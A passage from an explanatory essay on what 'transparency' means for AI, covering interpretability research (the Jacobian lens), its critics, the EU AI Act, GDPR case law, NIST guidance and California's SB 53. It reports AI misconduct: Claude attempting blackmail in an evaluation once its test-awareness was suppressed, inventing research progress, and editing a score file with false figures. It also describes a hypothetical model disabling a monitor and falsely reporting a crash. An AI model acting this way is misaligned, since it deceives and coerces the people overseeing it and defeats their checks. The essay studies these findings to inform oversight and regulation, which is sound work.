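A method from July 2026 avoids some of this work. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for concepts that a model could put into words if someone asked. They call their tool the *Jacobian lens*, after the mathematical object it uses. For each layer ℓ, they calculate

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

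The term in brackets measures how a small change in the activations at layer ℓ, at word *t*, would affect the final layer at that word or a later one, *t'*. The symbol 𝔼 denotes the average of this effect over word positions and a thousand prompts. The researchers then multiply the activations from a new prompt by *J_ℓ* and convert the result into a score for every word in the model's vocabulary, just as the model does at its last layer. The highest-scoring words are the ones those activations would, on average, make the model more likely to produce at some point. Averaging picks out concepts the model can generally put into words, regardless of how it uses them in a particular prompt.

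For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

They repeated this kind of swap on 50 prompts that needed an unstated middle step. The answer changed as predicted in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This is better evidence than one successful swap because it shows how often the prediction fails.

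The pattern for "spider" might contain a little of the pattern for "8", in which case the swap might simply insert the answer. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers themselves and compared the layers at which each swap worked. Swaps of the middle step took effect earlier, by a median of about 17%, as expected if the model works out the animal before the number of legs.

They also found that the model sometimes uses information without using the patterns that the lens reads. They gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. The model then answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, and "Bonjour" when asked for the word for "hello". But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, so it must also have represented the language in some other way. A bank that used the lens to check whether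 an applicant's name affected a decision could therefore miss an influence that didn't go through the patterns the lens reads.

The lens is also limited to concepts that the model's vocabulary covers with a single word or fragment, and its results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. Its output, a list such as "spider, legs, eight", doesn't show how the concepts are related. Gurnee and colleagues think the lens is useful for flagging transcripts that need review, but decline to say that monitoring with it would be sufficient.

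### When internals change a safety conclusion

Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to Anthropic's safety evaluations. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an assistant with access to company email and discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Claude never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, so anyone judging only its actions would have reported a perfect result.

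But in 71% of runs, Claude wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test, and the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". The researchers removed the patterns for 28 related words and word fragments and ran the test again. Claude mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. It still refused in most runs, often on ethical grounds, so recognising the test was only part of the reason for its good behaviour. Removing the patterns may also have disturbed something else in the model. Even so, the result is a good reason not to assume that a model poses no risk in use because it never attempted blackmail in a test.

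Evidence from internals can also make behaviour look less alarming. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes how an automated auditor gave Claude fabricated search results about Anthropic disbanding its interpretability team. Claude ignored them and reported invented research progress instead, which from the outside could look like covering up bad news about its developer. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while Claude read the results, which suggests that it had identified them as a *prompt injection*, text planted to manipulate a model. That is a more innocent reason to leave them out, though it doesn't excuse the invented progress.

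A third group of cases comes from the audit that Anthropic carried out before it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In one, Claude had to improve a system's performance score and edited the score file instead. The transcript already showed the edit. The lens also showed "realistic" as Claude decided to make the change and "manipulation" as it typed the false figures. The researchers take "realistic" as a sign that Claude wanted the numbers to look plausible. This makes an innocent mistake less likely, but it is an interpretation of a couple of words. It is weaker evidence than the blackmail experiment, in which the researchers changed something and measured the effect. These cases are not enough to show whether such methods can find deception more generally.

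### Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that this whole research programme starts from a mistake and isn't worth so much effort. Their article, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, appeared in the online magazine AI Frontiers in May 2025. It was partly a response to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that called for more such research.

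Their first argument is that neural networks are complex systems, in which behaviour emerges from huge numbers of weak interactions. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following every molecule, and psychologists don't explain people neuron by neuron. Their second argument is that an advanced model, whose weights take up terabytes, can't be compressed into an explanation that a person can grasp, which is perhaps a paragraph long. If a paragraph were enough, nobody would have needed such a large model. A short explanation has to leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

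Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the record of mechanistic interpretability. Google DeepMind researchers studying Chinchilla, a 70-billion-weight language model, spent months finding a group of neurons involved in one task, and those neurons performed less well when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders later did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages, and DeepMind deprioritised them. The newsletter edition of the essay says that DeepMind deprioritised mechanistic interpretability as a whole, while the website mentions only sparse autoencoders. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that returns have been "roughly nonexistent" and recommend representation engineering instead. Hendrycks helped develop that approach, so he isn't a neutral judge.

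The argument from complexity seems the weakest of the three. Living things are complex too, and biologists have learned a great deal about how hearts and cells work without following every molecule. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, had already argued that AI researchers should borrow the life sciences' strategies for discovering how a system's parts are organised, which they think is necessary to understand how the system works as a whole. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, go further and argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. The Dallas experiment found at least one intermediate step, but it doesn't show that most of what a model does will be as tidy.

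The compression argument is a good one against trying to explain a whole model. It is weaker for narrower questions, such as whether Claude used Texas as an intermediate step, because the answer can leave out nearly everything else. But the point about unusual cases is serious, and Anthropic's own results support it. The scrambled request for malware was an unusual input of the kind that matters for safety, and circuit tracing revealed almost nothing about how the model handled it.

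The record is mixed. Some of the failures that Hendrycks and Hiscott list, such as those of saliency maps, come from research that Olah wanted to distinguish from his own when he coined the term "mechanistic interpretability". The poor performance of sparse autoencoders on a practical task is a fairer criticism, since a method can produce intriguing pictures for years without beating a simple alternative. The blackmail experiment, which came after their essay, gave a useful reason to doubt a reassuring test. It doesn't clearly support their opponents, though, because the Jacobian lens reads patterns spread across many neurons and doesn't trace circuits. That makes it closer than the Dallas graph to the approach that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend.

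### Who learns of the findings

Almost everything known about the steps inside Claude comes from Anthropic's own staff, because Anthropic doesn't release the weights. Outsiders can send Claude the Dallas prompt and see that it answers "Austin". They can also question the labels and groupings in the interactive graphs Anthropic published. But they can't repeat the experiment of swapping Texas for California inside the model.

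Outsiders can test the methods on other models. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Decode and Goodfire worked together to replicate and extend circuit tracing, and Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues published the results on the website Neuronpedia. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the Jacobian lens on an open model. Such work can show that a method works on more than one model, but it can't confirm Anthropic's results for Claude, because another model may compute the same answer differently.

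Anthropic commissioned outside commentary on the July 2026 paper. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues proposed further tests, and Anthropic's researchers ran some of them before publishing. The commentary also includes a replication by Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, of some of the findings on an open-weight model. This is more scrutiny than most company research gets, but Anthropic chose the commentators and what to show them.

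Findings about a commercial model's internals therefore usually reach the public through disclosure, which has the same weaknesses here as elsewhere. A developer can publish the graphs that make sense and leave out the rest. Readers know about the 13 blackmail attempts, and that circuit tracing gave satisfying insight on only a quarter of prompts, because Anthropic chose to report both. Another company could run the same experiment, get a worse result and publish only the part with no blackmail attempts, and it wouldn't lose points in the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

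In the loan case, the developer's researchers might discover that the model refuses some applications because of a pattern linked to the applicant's neighbourhood. The applicant, the bank and the supervisor would not know this until the developer told them. Even a supervisor who demanded the developer's test results might not learn of it, unless the demand also covered research on the model's internals.

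## Which senses laws and official guidance use

What an applicant, a bank or a supervisor can demand depends on the wording of the rules that cover them. Lawmakers have used "transparency" to mean records of training data, the reasons behind a decision, and a notice telling people that they are talking to a chatbot. Asking the four sorting questions (what becomes visible, to whom, in what form, and who can check it) usually shows which meaning a clause uses, but a few clauses are too vague to classify this way.

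### The European Union's three-part definition

The EU's usage largely comes from ethics guidelines that the European Commission's expert group on AI published in 2019. The group divided "transparency" into traceability, explainability and communication, and PANELFIT, an EU-funded research project, repeats this division in its own guidelines.

Traceability means documenting a system's datasets, labelling, algorithms and decisions so that someone can later work out why a decision was wrong. Communication means telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and what its limitations are. Both are forms of disclosure, but an auditor would want the records, while a customer mostly needs the notice.

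Explainability is harder to assign to one sense. The group wanted people to be able to demand an explanation, suited to their expertise, whenever a system significantly affects their lives. The letter to the refused applicant is an explanation of this kind. But the group also included explanations of an organisation's design choices and its reasons for using the system, which the bank could take from meeting minutes without running the model. It also wanted humans to be able to understand and trace a system's decisions. Read strictly, that would require mechanistic insight, which nobody can yet supply for a model like Gemma.

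The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, inherited this mixture. Recital 27 refers to the 2019 guidelines and covers five things in one sentence about "transparency": traceability, explainability, making people aware that they are interacting with AI, informing deployers of a system's capabilities and limitations, and informing affected people of their rights. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, such as the bank. The *provider* is the company that developed the system or sells it under its own name. The fifth item concerns people's rights rather than the AI system, and a leaflet on how to complain would satisfy it. The mixture does limited harm because recitals only help courts interpret the binding articles and create no duties of their own.

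### Instructions for the bank

The Act bans some uses of AI outright and allows "high-risk" uses, such as assessing people's creditworthiness, only if they meet certain requirements. According to *Recital 72*, the Act requires "transparency" from providers of high-risk systems because of concern about the "opacity and complexity" of some systems. Under the recital, providers should design these systems so that deployers can understand how they work, and should supply instructions for use, with examples where appropriate.

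In Burrell's terms, instructions reduce secrecy, and if the provider writes them clearly, they also help readers without technical training. They don't reduce opacity that comes from the scale of a learned model, because the provider can't explain in a manual what it doesn't know. The recital doesn't distinguish these causes, so a reader could easily conclude that a good manual would solve all of them.

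The binding requirement is Article 13 of the EU AI Act. The adopted text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". This is much narrower than understanding how the system works. For example, a loan officer can interpret a risk score of 70% without knowing anything about the network's layers, if she knows that the score estimates the chance of default and that the bank refuses anyone above 25%.

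The instructions must cover the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, known circumstances that could create risks, the measures for human oversight, and the hardware and maintenance it needs. Article 13 requires disclosure of this information to the deployer, but not to the journalist or the applicant.

The provider must report how the system performs for specific groups of people only "when appropriate", and must describe any ability of the system to explain its outputs only "where applicable". The requirement to report performance for specific groups is the closest Article 13 comes to requiring the results of the name-swapping test. A provider could argue that reporting this wasn't appropriate, and the bank would have to know enough to disagree.

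Article 13 also requires the provider to describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret logs. Such logs could help in the case where the bank's software cut off the sentence about a second income, if they include what the model received. This requirement is the closest the article comes to Creel's run transparency.

*Article 13* does not apply yet. An annotated copy gives its start dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI covered by existing product-safety laws.

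### Chatbots, general-purpose models and refused applicants

Other articles in the same Act use different senses. Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, is about making people aware of AI. Providers must ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless it is obvious, and must mark synthetic images, audio, video and text so that software can detect them. Deployers must label deepfakes and tell people when emotion recognition is being used on them. These rules require disclosure, but often of a single fact. A bank could comply with the chatbot rule by putting "you are chatting with an AI" at the top of its loan page, without revealing anything about how it assesses loans.

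The Act's drafters evidently expected some readers to infer too much from such notices. According to the European Commission's *Recital 137*, meeting these obligations doesn't indicate that a system's use or output is lawful. A bank can therefore properly tell customers they are talking to a chatbot and still break discrimination law.

Article 53 requires much more detailed disclosure from providers of general-purpose models. A provider must prepare technical documentation that the EU's AI Office can request, and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. It must also publish a summary of the content used to train the model. These duties have applied since August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

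The technical documentation includes the architecture and the number of weights, neither of which explains why a model refuses a request. The public summary contains less information than the AI Office can obtain.

Only Article 86 gives the refused applicant a right of her own. If a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, and the decision significantly affects her in a way she thinks harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This is explanation of outputs, and the bank must provide it, not the developer. The bank would probably need the developer's help to do more than repeat the score.

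It is less clear when she can use this right. The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 13. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which kept its original date of August 2026, but it depends on the high-risk category, and the rules defining that category seem to be among those postponed to December 2027. A bank could reasonably argue that nobody can use the right before then.

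### Dun & Bradstreet and the €10 phone contract

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, anyone subject to a fully automated decision with significant effects can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The most important ruling on what this phrase means is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union.

A mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer the Court calls CK, because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her automatically and concluded that she couldn't afford it. When CK asked why, the agency told her that it had given certain sociodemographic data equal weighting, and supplied a score that indicated very good credit. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was not enough. The agency provided nothing more and the city of Vienna declined to enforce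 the ruling, so CK sued again.

The new court appointed an expert, who thought CK should get her data, the formula, the value the agency had assigned to each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after her own, so that CK could check the agency's answer. The Austrian court worried that without the list a company could give false information.

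The Court of Justice began with the word "meaningful" and found that the EU's translations of it differed. The Dutch version uses a word meaning "useful", the Romanian a word meaning "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish words meaning "important". The English and German words can refer to either intelligibility or value. The Court decided that these meanings complement one another, so a company has to satisfy all of them.

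The Court then held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she couldn't be expected to understand them. But the agency couldn't use the complexity of its calculations as a reason not to explain its decision. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

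That is a counterfactual explanation, and a bank that used a large language model could provide one by raising the income on the application and running it again to see whether it is approved. The ruling is therefore more practical than the phrase "actually applied" may suggest. That phrase could be read as requiring mechanistic insight, which the bank couldn't provide. An explanation from a second model that imitates the first would be harder to defend, for the reasons Rudin gives.

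The ruling is less helpful on who can check the explanation. CK can correct mistakes in her data, and the agency must explain why its "actual" assessment differed from the favourable score it sent her. But the Court did not give her the formula or the other scores. If the agency claims that some of the information is a trade secret, it must show that information to a data protection authority or a court, which decides how much she may see. The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever access would reveal a trade secret.

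An authority can therefore examine what lies behind the explanation, but someone usually has to persuade it to do so. Few people would pursue a dispute over €10 a month for as long as CK, whose case had reached a final court decision more than five years before this ruling and went back to Vienna after it.

The right also covers only some of the decisions that involve AI. The loan officer in the invented case made the final decision, so the bank might argue that the decision wasn't fully automated. But in an earlier case, *SCHUFA*, the Court held that producing a credit score can itself count as the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. So the bank would probably still have its duty if the officer always followed the model's recommendation.

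### Has explanation displaced disclosure?

Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022), in *Reclaiming transparency*, argue that an emphasis on explanation is bad for accountability. In their view, "transparency" originally meant that outsiders could see for themselves. When a company explains a system instead, it chooses what to reveal and how to present it, while the system itself stays secret.

Busuioc and colleagues compare AI companies to the European Central Bank. Under pressure to become more open, the bank argued in its annual reports that "transparency" also meant structuring information so that the public could understand it. This let it resist releasing raw documents while claiming to be transparent. Busuioc and colleagues think AI companies can do the same with explanations, particularly because different techniques can attribute one decision to different factors and no outsider is required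 to check the result. They also cite research showing that a model's owner can manipulate an explanation to hide bias from an auditor.

Critics of disclosure say that most people can't read source code, that the relevant facts may be buried in a mass of other material, and that cheats could use published rules to game a system. Busuioc and colleagues reply that journalists, researchers and campaign groups can read the material for everyone else and report problems. They also cite Rudin's point about gaming, that someone who "games" a credit score by paying off debts has done what the score was supposed to encourage.

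Busuioc and colleagues use the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as an example of what can go wrong. The tax authorities used an algorithm that disproportionately flagged families with a migration background, and wrongly accused families went bankrupt or lost custody of their children. When victims challenged the system, officials told them they couldn't access its inputs. Busuioc and colleagues feared that the AI Act would allow this to happen again, because it mainly gave information to the organisations that use AI and little to the people affected.

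They were writing about the Commission's draft, however, and the adopted Act differs in ways that matter to the argument.

| Their criticism of the draft | The adopted Act |
|---|---|
| Providers decide what "sufficiently transparent" means | Mostly unchanged: Article 13 keeps the phrase, and adds items about explaining and interpreting outputs |
| Affected people have no right to information | Changed: Article 86 gives some of them a right to an explanation |
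| Affected people can't complain to the supervising authority | Changed: Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach do so |
| The public database covers what providers register, not who uses the systems | Partly changed: public authorities must register their use, but police and migration entries aren't public |
| Authorities must keep what they learn confidential | Mostly unchanged, now in Article 78 |
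| Authorities can see source code on a reasoned request | Narrower: they must first exhaust other checks or find them insufficient |

Their claim holds up best for Article 13. A provider could fill in every required item without letting anyone see inside the system, and the additions since the draft mostly concern explanation. The changes to source-code access also support it. But the claim that the Act offers only communication and no accountability is now too strong. People can complain, public bodies have to register many of their systems, and general-purpose model providers have to disclose a summary of their training content, though it's often vague.

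*Dun & Bradstreet* partly supports the concern that companies will offer explanations in place of formulas and so keep their secrets. The Court preferred an intelligible explanation to the formula, but it did not let the company keep its secrets from the authorities. Someone like CK needs an explanation because she may not know what to dispute from the formula alone, and somebody on her side needs the formula to check whether the explanation is true.

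The disclosure that Busuioc and colleagues propose would also achieve less when the system is a large neural network. They recognize that seeing inside a system isn't the same as understanding it, and recommend that public authorities use readable models wherever these perform well enough. This is sensible advice for benefits and tax systems. Where no readable model performs well enough, they would have authorities publish the opaque model's source code, which would remove some secrecy but leave the learned computation as hard to understand as before.

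### American guidance on "interpretability"

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes "transparency" from related terms more explicitly than the EU does. Its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, uses "transparency" for what happened in a system, "explainability" for how the system made a decision, and "interpretability" for why it made the decision and what this means to the user.

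NIST's distinctions are useful, but its definitions of "explainability" and "interpretability" will confuse readers who know the terms from neural network research. NIST defines explainability as a representation of the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, and interpretability as the meaning of its output in light of the system's purpose. In mechanistic interpretability research, "interpretability" refers to the mechanisms. A bank could therefore truthfully call its model interpretable in NIST's sense because its officers know what a score of 70% means, even if nobody understands how the model produces that score.

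NIST's definition of explainability also leaves open whether an explanation must be causally accurate. It requires only a "representation" of a system's mechanisms, so a ranked list from SHAP might count. NIST does warn that a transparent system isn't necessarily accurate, secure or fair, a caveat that would improve many companies' statements.

Unlike most official documents, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 deals directly with the inner workings of AI models. It says that people poorly understand how frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose ones, work and often can't explain why a model produced a particular output. That makes the models hard to predict, and so hard to use in defence and other areas where lives are at stake. The plan recommends a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by the defence research agency DARPA.

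This correctly treats mechanistic insight as something researchers still have to produce, but a research programme creates no duty for developers. Even if the programme succeeded, the applicant or the supervisor would learn what its methods revealed only if some other rule required a company to use them and report the results.

### California's disclosure law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Almost all of its requirements concern disclosure, which is only one sense of the "transparency" in its title. According to *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, developers must publish a framework describing how they govern AI and what safeguards they use, publish a report on each new model, and tell the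 state about critical safety incidents. Staff of the California State Assembly described the bill as "very light-touch" and said it relied on "transparency as the means of ensuring safety and accountability".

The bill followed the advice of Bommasani and colleagues, whose motto was "trust but verify". Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) called its provisions "evidence-generating transparency measures" in an early analysis, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*. The idea is that the state doesn't yet know enough to write detailed safety rules, so it should first make companies reveal what they know. This is a reasonable way to regulate a new technology, but it works only for information that companies have or can be made to find out.

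The law also focuses on catastrophic risk, which, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, means a risk that could lead to more than 50 deaths or more than a billion dollars in damage. The harm that the name-swapping test on loan applications looks for is far below that threshold. Even if every document the developer published under SB 53 were honest and complete, the journalist might read them all and learn nothing about lending.

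In California, the public can read the frameworks and model reports, though developers can remove trade secrets and some security details. Incident reports and summaries of risks from a company's internal use of its own models go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). On its page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, Cal OES invites both developers and members of the public to submit incident reports confidentially. The public mostly can't read these reports, although a requirement for "transparency" about AI incidents might suggest that they can.

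### A model that deceives its developer

One type of reportable incident is a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count, so this clause would not cover OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra could evade its monitors when instructed to, or Claude's blackmail attempts in Anthropic's experiment.

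The developer generally has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. Most incidents are easy to discover, because a death or a billion dollars in damage is hard to overlook. But if a model successfully deceives its developer, the developer won't know there is anything to report. The clause therefore depends on the developer having some way to detect deception, though the law doesn't require a particular method.

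Suppose a model that writes code for its developer turns off a monitoring program and reports that the program crashed. If the developer keeps good logs, staff could notice that the program stopped just after the model issued a command. They might also find the plan in the model's written reasoning. If the logs are incomplete and the plan isn't in the written reasoning, staff would need evidence from the model's internals, and perhaps nobody would think to look for it. Two developers with identical models could therefore submit different reports, and the more careful developer would look worse.

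The clause is still useful because it forbids a company that has caught its model deceiving it from keeping quiet, and a whistleblower can cite the clause if the company tries. But a year without reports of deception would be weak evidence that none occurred.

Many other incidents fall outside the definition. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model count only if they result in death or injury. This is partly why *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) could still say in late November that companies decide how, when and what to report after their systems break out of their limits. SB 53 makes this untrue of the worst incidents, but it is a fair description of the rest. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) also points out that state laws require developers to report incidents but not to carry out any particular investigation or keep any particular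 evidence. In the example of the monitoring program, a company could report the crash and delete the logs that would show what caused it.

### Who verifies

SB 53 is weakest on verification. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) points out that the law holds companies to their own commitments but provides no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law firm ZwillGen notes that SB 53 left out the annual third-party audits in SB 1047, the stricter bill Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

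Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment on how to carry out SB 53, are more favourable. They describe the law as one that trusts companies to design their own risk management and empowers government to verify what they claim. But they also say that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government. They and the law's critics seem to disagree mainly about whether to call SB 53 a good first step or an inadequate law, and less about what is missing. (Several contributors now work for bodies with a stake in the answer. One is at Anthropic, which supported the bill, one at OpenAI and one at Cal OES.)

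California has since begun to fill the gap. In September 2026 Newsom signed one law creating a framework for independent audits and another creating a registry of auditors. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes a framework for audits that "can assess" models, although its headline suggests that companies must now undergo them. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that two months later, a panel advising Newsom was still recommending that the state require testing by independent auditors.

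The panel also wanted the state to consider choosing the auditors itself. A staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under some pressure to stay on good terms with companies to keep working with them. Other recommendations would cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. These changes would strengthen disclosure, but none of the recommendations CalMatters lists would require a developer to study its model's internals.

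New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups all three states' laws under "transparency", safety frameworks and incident reporting. It argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state laws with the EU's approach, finds broad agreement on the outlines but disagreement over definitions and scope. A company could therefore have to report an event in one place but not in another, even though officials in both would say they require transparency.

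### The clauses compared

| Text | What becomes visible, and to whom | Form | Who can check | Sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 EU guidelines (voluntary) | Data, processes, reasons and limitations; readers vary | Records, explanations, notices | Auditors, if an organisation lets them in | Several |
| AI Act, Recital 27 (not binding) | Five different things; deployers and affected people | Not specified | Not specified | Several |
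| AI Act, Recital 72 (not binding) | How a system works, its strengths and limitations; deployers | Design and instructions | Not specified | Mainly disclosure |
| AI Act, Article 13 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Purpose, accuracy, risks and how to interpret outputs; deployers | Instructions for use | Supervising authorities; deployers in part | Disclosure, with some explanation of outputs |
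| AI Act, Article 50 (since August 2026) | That AI is present or made the content; the public | Notices and marks | Supervising authorities; software, for marked content | Disclosure |
| AI Act, Article 53 (since August 2025) | Training, data and capabilities; AI Office, business customers and, in part, the public | Documentation and a public summary | AI Office | Disclosure |
| AI Act, Article 86 (date disputable) | The system's role in a decision; the affected person | An explanation | An authority or court, after a complaint | Explanation of outputs |
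| GDPR, after *Dun & Bradstreet* | How an automated decision used someone's data; that person | A concise explanation | A data protection authority or court | Explanation of outputs |
| NIST "transparency" (voluntary) | Information about a system and its outputs; people who interact with it | Not fixed | Not specified | Disclosure |
| NIST "explainability" (voluntary) | The mechanisms behind an operation; operators and users | A representation of them | Not specified | Explanation of outputs or mechanistic insight |
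| NIST "interpretability" (voluntary) | What an output means; users | Not fixed | Not specified | Explanation of outputs |
| AI Action Plan, 2025 | A network's internals; researchers | Research | Researchers | Mechanistic insight |
| SB 53, published documents (since January 2026) | Safeguards, capabilities and risk assessments; the public | Frameworks and model reports | Attorney general, whistleblowers | Disclosure |
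| SB 53, incidents (since January 2026) | Specified incidents; state officials | Confidential reports | State officials, in part | Disclosure, but deception needs detecting first |
| New York and Illinois | Safety frameworks and incidents; readers vary | Frameworks and reports | State officials | Disclosure |

No binding rule in the table requires anyone to produce mechanistic insight. That is probably wise for now. If a legislature demanded a causal account of every decision by a large language model, companies would have to stop using such models or, as seems more likely, submit explanations that only looked causal. A law could still require a developer to report whether it had studied the internals and what it found, since the developer would already know this.

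### The case for keeping the broad word

There is a good case for lawmakers to keep using the broad term "transparency", because holding a company to account takes several kinds of information. After a wrongful refusal, the applicant needs reasons, the supervisor needs test results and logs, and an expert witness may need access to the model. The Court of Justice treated the different meanings of "meaningful" as complementary, and lawmakers could do the same with the different kinds of transparency. If a statute covered only one kind, companies would have an excuse to refuse the others.

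A broad heading like "transparency" does little harm if each duty under it has its own definition. Applying Article 50 doesn't require deciding what the word means, because the article sets out who must tell whom what. SB 53 has the word in its title, which a journalist might misunderstand, but the law lists what developers must publish, so a court probably wouldn't.

The defence is much weaker where the law uses the word itself to state the duty, as Article 13 does. One provider might meet the requirement to be "sufficiently transparent" with a ranked list of factors for every decision, and another with accuracy figures and a page on how to read the score. Both could comply, because the Act requires only that the "type and degree" of transparency be appropriate. If a bank bought the second system and an applicant then invoked Article 86, the bank could have no explanation to give her.

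## How companies, critics and the press shift between senses

A court can usually work out what "transparency" requires in a statute, because the statute lists what someone must disclose. Essays, announcements and news reports rarely include such a list, so a writer can begin with one sense and end with another without the writer or the reader noticing.

### Amodei's mortgage example

*The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is mostly about mechanistic insight. Amodei writes that outsiders are often alarmed, rightly in his view, to learn that developers don't understand how their own models work. He attributes many problems to this ignorance. Developers can't rule out that a model will deceive them. They can't block every *jailbreak*, a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, because they learn of each one only when somebody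 tries it. Models improve predictions about proteins but often give biologists little insight into the biology. Nobody can tell whether a model might be sentient. Lenders can't use these models to assess mortgages, because the law requires those decisions to be explainable.

His wish to look inside the model makes sense for detecting deception. He compares testing a model for deceit by talking to it with asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer may tell you something, but you wouldn't rely on it.

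In his mortgage example, Amodei shifts from mechanistic insight to explanation of outputs. He writes that the inability to see inside models is "literally a legal blocker" to their use in mortgage decisions. But American law requires a lender only to give the principal reasons for a refusal. A lender could meet that duty with a short, accurate letter but not with a circuit diagram of the model.

He has a partial defence. The reasons in the letter should be the ones that determined the decision, and a bank that can't see inside its model may worry that it can't prove they were, so its lawyers might well keep the model out of mortgage lending. Understanding the model's internal workings would help the bank prove this, but so would running altered applications through the model, which any bank can do now. The law makes an opaque model harder to use, but it doesn't require anyone to see inside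 one.

Amodei makes the same shift when he discusses business. He says Anthropic will try to use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage, especially in industries that highly value "the ability to provide an explanation for decisions". A bank that bought a model for that ability might receive something like the Dallas graph, and a loan officer would still have to turn it into a letter explaining the decision.

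### When a shift matters

Many shifts are harmless. People use "black box" both for a secret scoring formula and for a network that nobody understands, and often the difference doesn't affect the argument. A shift matters when the evidence concerns one sense of transparency but the conclusion depends on another.

Applying this test means comparing what somebody would have to see for the conclusion to be true with what the evidence lets them see. If a newspaper reports that a developer has published a system card, so the public can now read about its safety tests, the conclusion requires disclosure, which the card provides. If the newspaper adds that the public now knows how the model makes decisions, the conclusion requires mechanistic insight, which the card doesn't provide. The reporter could still support the second claim with an argument that connects disclosure to mechanistic insight,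 for example by pointing to a section of the card that reports experiments on the model's internals.

Amodei's main conclusion is that researchers, companies and governments should put more effort into interpretability. It passes the test because his arguments about deception and jailbreaks would still support it if he deleted the mortgage example. His narrower claim about mortgage law fails the test.

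### Amodei's recommendations to governments

Amodei separates the senses more carefully when discussing policy. He calls a reliable internal check an "MRI for AI" and thinks governments should not yet require one, because "it's not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". He would instead require companies to disclose their safety and security practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. This would be disclosure about mechanistic work, so a company that does no such work could comply by saying so.

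Amodei repeatedly calls models "opaque", but his remedy for opacity is "interpretability". He uses "transparency" and "transparently" only three times, always about what companies publish. In ordinary English, though, transparency is the opposite of opacity. A reader who learns at the start that opacity causes many of AI's risks, and at the end that Amodei supports "light-touch transparency legislation", could easily conclude that the legislation would make models less opaque.

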